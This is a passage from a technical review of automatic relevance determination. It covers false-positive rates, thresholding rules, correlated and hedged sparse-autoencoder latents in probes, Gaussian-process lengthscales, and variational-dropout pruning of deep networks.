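| Size threshold | 3.39 | 3.21 | 13% |
| Density threshold | 5.72 | 2.90 | 21% |
| Charge per nonzero weight | 12.76 | 2.74 | 36% |

Size thresholding removed about 62 false terms, but it also caused roughly one more relevant term to be missed. Most of the misses were hard to avoid, since about 2 of 25 standard Gaussian weights will lie within 0.1 of zero. The threshold also reduced the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights from 1.2 to 0.35.

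Noise inflation and the per-weight penalty, which are equivalent for orthogonal features, gave very different results here. Their settings were tuned separately, which may explain part of the difference. Correlation between features also matters, because deleting one feature changes the estimates of the others, so a rule that deletes and refits can then delete more. With orthogonal features, the other estimates don't change, so there is only one round of deletions.

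The test suits size thresholding because all the true weights come from one distribution and few are tiny. The test may also be unfair to the variance penalty. Rudy and Sapsis used a version of the penalty that stops growing once a prior variance reaches 0.1. They varied only the penalty's strength, and they say that searching over both the strength and the 0.1 cutoff might give better results.

A second test had more features than observations. It used 250 measurements of a function built from 50 waves out of 900 candidates. All five additions again gave smaller errors and far fewer false terms than plain ARD. This time the thresholds missed noticeably more of the true waves, while noise inflation and the variance penalty missed fewer than plain ARD, which the paper describes as contrary to intuition.

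### Recovering equations of motion

The remaining tests again involve the engineer's problem of finding an equation of motion in a library of candidate terms. The target is a rate of change estimated from a recorded trajectory.

The Lorenz 63 system, a standard example of chaos, has three variables and seven terms in its three equations. The library had 56 polynomial terms for each equation, and the recorded trajectories had 1% noise. Over ten trials, noise inflation and the three thresholds produced much sparser equations than plain ARD or the variance penalty, and noise inflation did so without missing any more true terms. Size thresholding did better than the other two thresholds. The authors suggest this may be because none of the true coefficients is small.

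The Lorenz 96 system had 40 variables, with 861 candidate terms for each variable's equation. With each addition, the most common number of false terms in an equation was zero. But the overall error in the coefficients hardly improved, so the false terms in plain ARD's equations must have been small. The per-weight penalty sometimes deleted the system's constant forcing term, whose true value is 16. This can happen because the rule measures a coefficient in standard errors, so it can delete a large one that the data determine poorly.

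None of the methods worked on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models chaos in space and time and has three terms on its right-hand side. They failed even with only 25 candidate terms in the library and 0.1% noise. The additions made the equations shorter but increased the error and missed many more true terms. The variance penalty most often missed all three.

This 2020 result shows a problem that no cutoff can fix. One of the true terms is a fourth derivative, which Rudy and Sapsis computed from noisy values on a grid with a spacing of about 0.2. Even a simple finite-difference formula for that derivative multiplies independent noise by more than 5,000, so noise of 0.1% becomes several times as large as the data. ARD treats the features as exact and only the outcome as noisy, so when a feature is mostly noise, its estimated weight is a poor guide to the true one.

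### The cost of a higher cutoff

The table shows the effect of raising the cutoff in the previous section's example, where a probe has 16,384 orthogonal latents, 20 of which are relevant. The last column gives the chance of missing a latent whose true weight is four standard errors.

| Cutoff (standard errors) | Equivalent α | Expected false positives | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain ARD) | 1 | 5,190 | 0.1% |
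| 2 | 4 | 745 | 2% |
| 3 | 9 | 44 | 16% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.01 | 84% |

A cutoff of four standard errors reduces the number of false positives from thousands to about one. But it also misses half of the latents whose true weight is exactly four standard errors, because noise is as likely to push their estimates below the cutoff as above it. It misses only about 2% of the latents whose true weight is six standard errors.

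ARD has the same problem in radio. *Joint Detection and Super-Resolution Estimation of Multipath Signal Parameters* (2015) uses ARD to estimate how many paths a signal takes to reach a receiver. The paper explains that ARD's built-in cutoff amounts to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, where a component's estimated power equals that of the noise. In practice this cutoff produced too many paths, and the false ones had small but nonzero weights. The paper uses a hypothesis test to choose a higher cutoff. On the same scale, a cutoff of four standard errors is 12 decibels.

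### Why a small threshold works with enough data

More data eases the trade-off between false positives and misses. As the number of observations n grows, an irrelevant feature's estimate and its standard error both shrink like 1/√n. Plain ARD therefore still keeps 31.7% of such features, but their weights get smaller.

Suppose the noise and every latent have a standard deviation of 1, so that s = 1/√n, and the smallest relevant weight is 0.02. With 20,000 observations, s is about 0.007 and the largest irrelevant estimate will be around 0.03, so size alone can't distinguish the smallest relevant weight from the irrelevant ones. A size threshold of 0.01 would leave about 870 false positives and miss a weight of 0.02 about 18% of the time.

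With two million observations, the standard error s is 0.0007 and the largest irrelevant estimate will be around 0.003. Plain ARD still keeps about 5,190 irrelevant latents. The threshold of 0.01 now removes all of them, and a weight of 0.02 is about 14 standard errors above it. Any threshold between roughly 0.004 and 0.016 would work equally well, so the exact value no longer matters much.

Ho and Nguyen (2025), in *Variable selection via thresholding*, prove a general version of this argument. Their method takes any suitable estimate of the weights and a list of candidate thresholds, then chooses a threshold by balancing prediction error against a penalty on lower thresholds. With a fixed number of features, the probability of selecting exactly the right ones approaches 1 as the data grow. The main condition is that the smallest candidate threshold lies below the smallest true weight, which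 the user does not know. The theorem also does not specify how many observations are needed.

### How to choose the threshold

For the 250-feature and wave tests, Rudy and Sapsis chose every setting with a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each term to a measure of misfit. In the equation tests, the criterion gave better scores to models with false terms even when the true model was among the candidates. They suspect this happened because the errors were not Gaussian and were correlated between neighbouring time points. For these tests, they instead chose the settings that produced models closest to the true equations. They acknowledge that this is impossible in a real application, so the Lorenz results show what each method can achieve with ideal tuning.

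Even when its assumptions hold, the ordinary AIC keeps many irrelevant features. Dropping an orthogonal feature raises the misfit by z²/s² and lowers the penalty by 2, so AIC keeps every feature whose estimate is more than √2 standard errors from zero. In the example with 16,384 latents, that leaves about 2,570 false positives. The Bayesian information criterion uses a penalty of log n per feature instead, and with 16,384 observations it would leave about 30. AIC is designed for prediction, where a few thousand tiny weights may do little harm. *Variational Bayesian Sparse Negative Binomial Regression* (2026), which deals with count data, nonetheless uses AIC to pick a size threshold from a grid, citing predictive accuracy.

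Cai lists several other rules for turning relevance scores into a selection. A user can sort the scores and cut at the largest gap, but this fails if the scores decline smoothly. A better method is to add inputs known to be irrelevant and check their scores. For a probe, one could shuffle some latents across prompts, which destroys any link with the behaviour. If a third of the shuffled latents are selected, about a third of the irrelevant real latents probably are too.

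But shuffling also destroys the correlations between latents, so shuffled copies may be a poor baseline for latents that usually fire together. Knockoffs address this problem. They are synthetic features that imitate the correlations of the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. Comparing each real feature with its knockoff can limit the expected share of false positives among the selected features, which a threshold on ARD's scores alone cannot guarantee.

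Sometimes the application determines where to set the cutoff. In *Efficient SCA Algorithms for Sparse Bayesian Learning*, Ollila, Esfandiari and colleagues (2026) use the ARD objective to detect which of many wireless devices are transmitting. Because its solution "may not be sufficiently sparse", they delete the weakest signals afterwards. If they know the number of active devices, they keep that many signals. Otherwise they use a threshold, which an operator can set to balance missed devices against false alarms.

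### Where other sparse priors make the decision

The main alternatives to the ARD prior change the fit, but each still requires a choice, made by hand or by an automatic rule, about which features to keep.

A spike-and-slab prior either sets a feature's weight to exactly zero (the spike) or draws it from a broad distribution (the slab). The posterior then gives the probability that each feature belongs in the model. Each weight's posterior average is still nonzero, so a user who wants a list of features has to put a cutoff on these probabilities, usually one half.

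Li, Tokdar and Xu (2025), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic approach to sparse estimation*, tested this cutoff on 200 observations with 20 relevant features. When the features had a correlation of 0.3, it selected exactly the right 20. At a correlation of 0.95, it found only 28% of the relevant features when there were 200 features in total, and 5% when there were 2,000. Because correlated features have overlapping explanatory power, each one's probability can stay below one half even when the group clearly matters. The cutoff could also miss latents that tend to fire together.

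The horseshoe prior is closer to ARD. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with its own variance, multiplied by a scale that all the weights share. Like Neal's sampling, the method averages over the variances and leaves no exact zeros, so features are selected entirely after the fit. The selection rule can greatly affect the result. With 200 features and a correlation of 0.95, Li and colleagues applied two rules to the same horseshoe posterior. A lasso-type penalty selected 62 features on average, of which 67% were false. A penalty that was lighter on large weights selected 22, of which 14% were false, and still found 94% of the relevant features.

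Projection predictive selection first fits a full model, then looks for a smaller model whose predictions stay close to the full model's. The user decides how much predictive accuracy to give up. Li and colleagues similarly take the sparsest set of weights whose prediction error is compatible with that of the full posterior. They judge compatibility by a 90% interval, and that level is also a choice.

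The method in *Bayesian Masking* (Kondo, Maeda and Hayashi, 2015) comes closest to deciding which features to keep during the fit itself. It puts almost no prior on the weights. Instead, random masks switch each feature on or off for each observation, and the method learns how often each feature should be on. Its objective penalizes that rate, which drives the rates of irrelevant features towards zero. The program removes a feature when its rate falls below a small numerical cutoff, set to machine precision in one experiment, but the penalty mainly determines which features are removed. Unlike ARD's built-in cutoff, this penalty becomes stricter as the number of observations grows.

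In tests with 10 to 100 features, half of them irrelevant, Bayesian masking removed a larger share of the irrelevant features than ARD or the lasso, but slightly more of its deletions were of relevant features. Kondo and colleagues judged it the best of the three overall, using a score that gives equal weight to finding the irrelevant features and to deleting only those.

### Is the threshold a patch or a price?

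An added threshold can reasonably be called a patch, because part of ARD's appeal is that it has nothing to tune, and a threshold has to be tuned. Ho and Nguyen describe the usual practice of discarding small coefficients as "ad hoc", and Cai calls the choice of rule consequential and "somewhat arbitrary". Two researchers could fit the same probe to the same data, choose different thresholds, and publish lists of 5,000 latents and 20 latents.

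The opposing view is that a threshold states what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a feature is relevant. Keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and dropping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. The best rule is to keep the feature when p is at least

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

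The usual cutoff of 0.5 therefore treats a false inclusion and a false exclusion as equally bad. *Proximal Empirical Bayes for Sparse Regression with Posterior Decision Support* (2026) gives the example of a cutoff of 0.75, which treats a false inclusion as three times as bad as a false exclusion.

The same reasoning can put a price on ARD's own cutoff. In the example with 16,384 latents, suppose that the 20 relevant weights come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of five standard errors. The odds that a latent with estimate z is relevant are then

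(20/16,364) × (1/√26) × exp(25z²/52s²).

At z = s, or one standard error, the odds that a latent is relevant are about 1 to 2,600. Keeping such a latent makes sense only if missing a relevant latent is at least 2,600 times as bad as including an irrelevant one. At four standard errors, missing a relevant latent needs to be only about twice as bad. If both errors are equally bad, the best cutoff is 4.2 standard errors, which would keep about 8 of the 20 relevant latents and, on average, 0.5 irrelevant ones.

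These numbers depend on guesses about how many latents matter and how strongly, and real latents are correlated. Plain ARD has no setting to choose, but it still uses a cutoff of one standard error, whether 20 latents are relevant or 10,000 and whatever the list is for. A researcher who plans to check every candidate with a quick experiment might accept a low cutoff, whereas someone publishing the list as an explanation should want a much higher one. Adding a threshold or leaving it out is arbitrary unless someone gives a reason for the choice.

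A size threshold sets how large an effect must be to matter, which a cutoff in standard errors does not do. This matters with very large data sets, where even a negligible true weight can be many standard errors from zero and so survive such a cutoff. For this kind of reason, *Online sparse Bayesian identification of nonlinear time-varying systems* (2026) defines its active terms by size, counting only those that make a practically significant contribution, after putting the candidate terms on a common scale. For a probe on latents, a researcher would likewise need to rescale the latents for one size threshold to mean the same thing for all of them.

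## Are the features that survive the important ones?

A threshold shortens ARD's list of features by keeping those with the largest estimated weights, so it helps only if those weights reflect importance. An irrelevant feature can survive in place of a relevant one with which it is correlated. Nonlinear models have a further problem, because the scale ARD learns for an input depends on both the size and the shape of the input's effect.

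### Two nearly identical features

Suppose features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, and only x₁ affects the outcome, with a true weight of 5. Both features have length 1 and the noise has variance 1, so fitting either feature alone gives the weight estimate zᵢ = xᵢᵀy, with a standard error of 1.

If ARD keeps only feature i, the cost L at the best prior variance is, apart from a constant,

log zᵢ² − zᵢ².

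Above the built-in cutoff, this falls as zᵢ grows, so the evidence is higher for whichever feature fits the outcome better by itself. The other feature then joins it if it passes Faul and Tipping's test, Q² > S. The table shows two data sets that differ only slightly.

| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for x₁ alone | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Estimate for x₂ alone | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| Survivor | x₁ | x₂ |
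| Q² for the other feature | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| S for the other feature | 0.059 | 0.058 |

Changing one estimate by a tenth of a standard error changes which feature survives. In data set A, the evidence for x₁ alone is only 1.27 times the evidence for x₂ alone, yet x₁ gets a weight of 4.8 and x₂ gets exactly zero. The fitted weights don't show how close the decision was.

Such swaps are common. The difference between the two estimates has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the irrelevant copy fits better in 36% of data sets. Reducing this to 2.5% would require a true weight of about 28 standard errors, and therefore about 31 times as much data. A higher cutoff would not help much, because the wrong survivor looks just as strong as the right one.

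ARD also removes features that matter. If two features each have a true weight of 2.5, ARD keeps both only when their separate estimates agree to within about 0.005, which happens in roughly 3% of data sets. In nearly all other data sets, it deletes a feature responsible for half of the effect. Predictions get only slightly worse, because the remaining feature's weight increases to compensate.

Cai recommends running ARD from several starting points, because different starts can lead to different selections. That would not reveal the problem here, since each data set in the table has only one optimum. Refitting on random subsets of the data would be a better check, because the surviving feature would keep changing between subsets.

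ARD can select features well even when they are correlated. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (Ament, 2021) shows that one ARD algorithm turns into stepwise regression, which adds or deletes one feature at a time, as the assumed noise goes to zero. In the paper's experiments, both the ARD algorithm and its zero-noise version performed well with correlated features.

Another response is to change the prior. Wu, Koyejo and Pillow (2017), in *Dependent relevance determination for smooth and structured sparse regression*, say ARD's primary shortcoming is that it treats the prior variances as independent, so it doesn't favour keeping or removing neighbouring weights together. Their prior makes the variances of nearby weights similar, and on brain-imaging data it gave more interpretable weights and better predictions than comparable methods. A researcher applying this approach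 to latents would first have to define which ones count as close, because latents don't have natural neighbours as brain locations do.

### What happens to the error rates?

Rudy and Sapsis tested how correlation affects two of their modified methods, noise inflation and the penalty for each nonzero weight. They used 100 features and 100 observations, varied the condition number of the feature matrix, and averaged the error rates over 1,000 trials at each of two noise levels. The two methods select the same features when the features are orthogonal, but their selections differed once the features were correlated. Rudy and Sapsis give no formula for correlated features, so the exact false positive rates for orthogonal features, including ARD's 31.7%, do not apply to them.

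If an irrelevant copy replaces a relevant feature, the test records one false positive and one false negative. But the test probably contained few near-copies. Rudy and Sapsis spaced the singular values evenly between 1 and the inverse of the condition number. If the singular vectors pointed in random directions, a typical pair of features would have a correlation of only about 0.1, however large the condition number. The pair in the table above, by contrast, has a condition number of 14. A single condition number is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular surviving feature has a near-copy.

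### Correlated, split and merged latents

For a probe, two latents are near-copies if they fire on the same inputs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model. They paired latents with their nearest neighbours, the latents with the most similar directions in activation space. The median correlation between paired latents' activations was at most 0.03, so near-copies do not seem typical. Correlations could be higher in a probe that averages activations over whole prompts, because related words tend to appear in the same text.

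Similar directions cause more trouble when the task is to reconstruct an activation from a few latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that correlations in language-model activations produce dictionaries of highly similar directions. In its experiments, the elastic net, which combines ridge regression and the lasso, activated more than 200 latents at a time, with a median condition number above 10¹³. The adaptive lasso was also unstable. Like Wipf and Nagarajan's version of ARD, it gives each weight its own penalty strength.

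A more serious problem for selection is that one latent can mix several concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this mixing, which it calls feature hedging, happens when an autoencoder has too few latents for the concepts in its data and those concepts are correlated. Its simplest example has two concepts and one latent. Concept 1 is present in 25% of inputs, and concept 2 appears in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent should represent concept 1 alone, but training gives it a component of concept 2 about a quarter as large.

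This is the result of minimising the reconstruction error. Let a and b be the latent's components along the two concepts, with a² + b² = 1. Leaving out the bias term, the error is smallest when

0.20a² + 0.05(a + b)²

is largest. The first term comes from inputs with concept 1 alone and the second from inputs with both. The maximum is at b/a ≈ 0.24, in line with the experiment. If the concepts tend to avoid each other, the latent instead acquires a negative component of the missing one.

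Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in autoencoders for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how much further the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions than along random ones. Any extra movement suggests that the old latents had been representing part of the new concepts. Hedging was far worse in narrow autoencoders, but it did not disappear even with 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages drew most heavily on an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link to them.

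Because of hedging, a latent that ARD rightly keeps in a probe can still mislead the reader. Suppose a behaviour depends only on concept 2 in the example above. The single latent fires about 24% more strongly when concept 2 is present, so ARD will keep it if there is enough data. A researcher who labels latents by what usually activates them would then conclude that the behaviour depends on concept 1.

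Wider autoencoders hedge less but have more trouble with splitting. Chanin and colleagues describe a form of this called feature absorption, in which a latent for US cities fails to fire on New York or Detroit because more specific latents fire instead. A probe for US cities would then need the general latent and a specific latent for each exception. If New York rarely appears in the probe's data, ARD may drop the New York latent, even though New York is a US city.

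Allowing fewer latents to fire at once does not make them purer either. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a synthetic data set with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. When they limited the autoencoder to 5 active latents, every latent mixed several concepts. The trained autoencoder still had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that used the true concepts under the same limit. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents.

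### Would the same latent exist in another autoencoder?

Even if ARD selects the same latents every time, those latents may depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

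The unstable latents mattered less to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, and this still harmed reconstruction much less. But together the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed, so they were not pure noise. If a behaviour depends on such a region, the random seed partly determines which latents ARD lists. Giving the whole group one shared prior variance would make ARD keep or remove it as a unit.

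How many latents are stable depends on the training settings. Lim and colleagues counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. By that standard, 64% of latents were stable when 64 could fire at once, but only 3% when 256 could, a setting in which most latents rarely fired. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. The best single predictor of stability was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, so a researcher can estimate, without training more autoencoders, which survivors are likely to recur.

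A latent can also track a concept on the training data but not on other data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) traced one probe's poor performance on a new kind of data to a latent that no longer tracked its concept there.

### When the ARD scale measures curvature

In linear regression, the prior variance at least reflects the size of a weight. In a Gaussian process, which is a prior over whole functions, ARD learns a lengthscale ℓⱼ for each input instead. The usual covariance between the function's values at two points x and x′ is

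σ_f² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²),

where σ_f sets the overall size of the function. Users commonly read 1/ℓⱼ as the relevance of input j.

Under this prior, the typical slope along input j is σ_f/ℓⱼ and the typical curvature is √3σ_f/ℓⱼ². Doubling both σ_f and ℓⱼ leaves the slope unchanged and halves the curvature. A steep straight line therefore fits best with a large σ_f and a long lengthscale, so an input with a strong linear effect can look irrelevant, while one with a small but wavy effect can look important because it needs a short lengthscale.

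Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, showed this with eight equally important inputs. The outcome was the sum of one sine curve per input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over the range of the data, the curves ran from almost a straight line to a full wave, and each contributed a variance of 1. The ARD values, averaged over 200 data sets of 300 points, were far lower for the nearly straight curves than for the wavy ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, repeated the test and found ARD values close to zero for half of the inputs.

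The problem also arises in additive models, in which each input has its own smooth curve. *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection Using variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (2024) applies ARD to these models, where the prior variance measures how rough each curve is.

Neural networks have a similar ambiguity. A hidden unit with input weight u and output weight v contributes v·tanh(ux). When u is small, this is almost the straight line vux, and halving u while doubling v barely changes the output. An input with a strong linear effect can therefore have small input weights and a small ARD variance. A curved effect needs a larger u, so that ux reaches the bend in tanh. The connection with Gaussian processes is close, since Neal proved that a suitably scaled network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows.

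### Ranking inputs by their effect on predictions

Both groups propose ranking inputs by how much they affect the fitted model's predictions. They would still fit the model with ARD, but would not use its lengthscales to judge relevance.

Piironen and Vehtari apply projection predictive selection to Gaussian processes. To score an input, they remove it and measure how much the smaller model's predictions still differ from the full model's. In the test with eight sine curves, this difference was about the same for all eight inputs. But searching for good combinations of inputs is slow. In 2015, it took 15 hours for a crime data set with 102 inputs.

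Paananen and colleagues offer two cheaper scores, both averaged over the training points:

- **The KL score** moves one input by a tiny amount and measures how much the predicted distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussian noise, it is essentially the slope of the prediction divided by its uncertainty.
- **The VAR score** varies one input over the values that are plausible given the other inputs, and measures the variance of the prediction.

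With normally distributed inputs, both scores were almost equal across the eight sine curves. With uniformly distributed inputs, both were still higher for the wavy curves, though this bias was much weaker than ARD's. The KL score is higher for wavy curves because it measures slope. The full wave has an average absolute slope of about 2.8, compared with 1.7 for the nearly straight curve, even though both contribute the same variance.

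Paananen and colleagues also used ARD and the two scores to choose inputs for five real data sets, with 50 random splits of each. Inputs chosen with the scores generally gave better predictions than the same number chosen with ARD, especially for the first three or four inputs. The scores also ranked inputs more consistently. On the Boston housing data, both scores ranked the same input first in most splits, while ARD's top-ranked input varied among three others. The data sets had between 7 and 102 inputs, far fewer than the number of latents in a typical autoencoder.

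Near-copies remain a problem even with better scores. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one leaves the predictions almost unchanged, so projection gives both a score near zero when it removes them one at a time. Adding inputs one by one avoids this, but which copy to add first is still arbitrary.

### What can ARD show about a network's inputs?

A developer can put an ARD prior on the inputs while training a network, as MacKay did. The learned variances then describe how that network weights its inputs, although they can confound size with curvature. They don't describe how a network trained without the prior weights its inputs.

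A researcher can study an existing network by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the network's outputs from its inputs. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (2023) describes fitting a small model to the output of a larger one as a popular approach in many fields. A surrogate with an ARD prior can show which inputs are useful for predicting the network's outputs.

Whether the surviving inputs are the ones the network relies on depends on how the researcher chose the examples. Suppose a loan-scoring network uses income and ignores postcode, but the two are closely related among real customers. A surrogate fitted to real applications may keep postcode and drop income. The researcher can fix this by varying income and postcode independently, since the network can be run on any input. This removes the correlation, but some of the resulting applications will be unlike any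 the network normally receives.

The same approach works for text. A researcher could take a prompt with 20 removable words, delete each word with probability one half, and fit a linear surrogate to the network's tendency to refuse. The deletions are independent, so ARD should behave nearly as it does in the orthogonal case. If only three words matter, plain ARD will keep about five of the other 17.

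A linear surrogate can also miss words that matter. Suppose the network refuses when exactly one of two words is present. Under random deletion, neither word alone is correlated with refusal, so ARD would remove each about 68% of the time. A Gaussian process could represent this interaction, but it becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows. Cai considers selection by lengthscale unreliable for small data sets with more than a few tens of inputs.

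Using one lengthscale per input also hides effects that occur only in some cases. Paananen and colleagues give the example of a medical measurement that is uninformative for most patients but decisive for a few. Their scores can reveal such an effect because they can be calculated separately at each point. Even a surrogate that reproduces every output describes only how the outputs depend on the inputs, so finding which parts of the network are responsible requires intervening on those parts.

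## Do ARD-type priors prune deep networks without a threshold?

ARD-type priors mostly do not prune deep networks without a threshold. Researchers have used them to remove 95% or more of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the final choice of which weights to delete usually depends on a threshold or a target sparsity. Some of the sparsity also comes from approximating the evidence, which can remove weights that exact ARD would keep.

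### A bound in place of the evidence

The evidence has a formula in linear regression but not in a deep network, because the network's output depends on products of weights and on nonlinear functions of them. Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, call this a principal limitation of closed-form ARD and cite only a few attempts to overcome it.

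Those attempts mostly use variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution q. The usual choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian with a mean μ and a noise variance v. Training then maximises

E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q, prior).

The first term measures how well the network fits the data when its weights are random draws from q. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The whole expression never exceeds the log evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound. At each training step, the program draws random weights from q and adjusts q's means and variances by gradient descent.

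The ratio α = v/μ², which is unrelated to the noise-inflation factor α used earlier, compares a weight's noise with its size. It comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disturbs a network's activity to prevent overfitting. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) reinterpreted dropout with Gaussian noise as variational inference and proposed learning the dropout rate from the data. A given α corresponds to a dropout rate of α/(1 + α). A weight with a very large α is almost pure noise, so deleting it should change little.

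With an ARD prior of variance γ, the penalty for one weight is

½ [log(γ/v) + (μ² + v)/γ − 1].

This is smallest at γ = μ² + v, which is also the update that expectation-maximisation uses in linear ARD. Substituting it back leaves

½ log(1 + μ²/v) = ½ log(1 + 1/α).

The penalty approaches zero as α goes to infinity and grows as the weight becomes better determined. It depends only on α, so changing a weight's units doesn't affect the penalty.

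### Three methods and their pruning rules

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own α. Their prior is log-uniform, meaning proportional to 1/|w|, the same prior that Tipping obtained by averaging over the variances. It has no variances to learn. Its exact penalty has no simple formula, so they fitted one:

½ log(1 + 1/α) + 0.64 [1 − sigmoid(1.87 + 1.49 log α)].

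The KL penalty in sparse variational dropout is the ARD penalty plus a term between 0 and 0.64. Because training is random, weights cannot converge exactly to zero, so Molchanov and colleagues deleted every weight with log α above 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 0.95. They did not derive the value 3, but reported that the deletions usually did no harm and that the network needed no further training afterwards.

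Their results were striking at the time. LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, kept one weight in 280 with no loss of accuracy. A larger VGG-type image classifier kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%.

Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, replaced the log-uniform prior with a true ARD prior, which makes the penalty exactly ½ log(1 + 1/α). The results hardly changed. On the VGG-type network, the ARD version kept one weight in 34 with 7.75% error, compared with one in 38 with 8.08% error for sparse variational dropout.

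For both methods, however, they deleted weights with |μ| below 0.01, a size threshold that ignores α. A weight with a mean of 0.009 and a noise standard deviation of 0.0067, the typical starting value in their experiments, has a log α of about −0.6, so the earlier rule would keep it, but this one deletes it.

They also tried a Gamma prior on each inverse variance. Moving one of its parameters from 0.505 to 0.520 raised compression from 52-fold to 136-fold, while the error rose from 7.46% to 7.94%. The user can therefore control sparsity through the prior, but has to choose the parameter's value.

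Deleting scattered weights saves little computing time, so Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, pruned whole neurons and convolutional filters. The weights in each neuron or filter form a group that shares a random scale, and the group's α is the variance of that scale divided by its squared mean. Their first prior puts the sparse variational dropout penalty on α and a standard Gaussian penalty on the individual weights. They deleted a group when log α reached a threshold t. Their second prior was the horseshoe, with a similar rule based on the most probable value of the scale. They chose t by looking at the values, which usually formed "two well separated clusters (signal and noise)".

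On a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, the first group prior kept 278 inputs and 98 and 13 neurons, while sparse variational dropout kept 512 inputs and 114 and 72 neurons. But the group prior kept 10.8% of the weights and sparse variational dropout only 2.2%, so which network is sparser depends on whether one counts inputs and neurons or weights.

### What log α = 3 means in standard errors

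Orthogonal linear features with a known noise level give an exact answer. The true posterior is then a product of independent Gaussians, so the variational bound can equal the log evidence and the solution is the same as ARD's. For a kept weight with estimate z and standard error s, dividing ARD's posterior variance by its squared posterior mean gives

α = s²/(z² − s²).

The dropout rate α/(1 + α) simplifies to s²/z², which is also the fraction by which ARD shrinks the estimate. The table converts thresholds on log α into standard errors.

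| Delete if log α is above | Dropout rate | Cutoff (standard errors) | Irrelevant weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1 | 1.00 | 31.7% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 30.6% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 28.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.27 | 20.5% |
| −2.7 | 0.06 | 3.99 | 0.007% |

The rule at 3, which deletes weights with a dropout rate above 0.95, removes almost nothing that ARD's built-in cutoff would not remove anyway. It mainly catches weights that are already shrinking to zero, so it is close to a numerical cutoff. The log-uniform prior gives nearly the same result, with a cutoff of about 1.04 standard errors and 30% of irrelevant weights kept. To reach a cutoff of four standard errors, a user would have to delete every weight with a dropout rate above 0.06.

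Grouping does not lower the false positive rate either. If k orthogonal weights share one prior variance and have equal standard errors, ARD keeps the group whenever the average of z² exceeds s². ARD would therefore keep an irrelevant group of 300 weights, the number attached to each input in the network above, 49% of the time. The group's prior variance would be very small, but its input would still be listed among those kept.

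### Why deep networks lose far more weights

If 30.6% of irrelevant weights survived in a deep network, as in the linear case, the network could be at most about 69% sparse. Molchanov and colleagues reported 98.5% sparsity for the network with 300 and 100 hidden neurons, so the linear figure does not carry over.

This is even clearer in their test with random labels, where they shuffled the labels of the training images so that there was nothing to learn. Linear ARD would still keep nearly a third of its orthogonal features here, but sparse variational dropout deleted every weight and made the same prediction for every image.

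The independence of the weights in q explains part of the difference. Take a chain of L weights, one per layer, whose product multiplies a single input. Let z be the least-squares estimate of the product and s its standard error, and give each weight its own ARD prior. Write r for 1/(1 + α), which is the same for every weight in the best solution. Compared with setting all the weights to zero, keeping the chain changes the bound by

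(z²/2s²) rᴸ + (L/2) log(1 − r).

The first term is the improvement in fit, which falls with depth because the noise in each weight multiplies the noise in the others. The second is the penalty, which applies once per layer. The chain is worth keeping only if some r between 0 and 1 makes the total positive.

| Layers | Cutoff (standard errors) | Irrelevant chains kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31.7% |
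| 2 | 2.22 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.04 | 0.2% |

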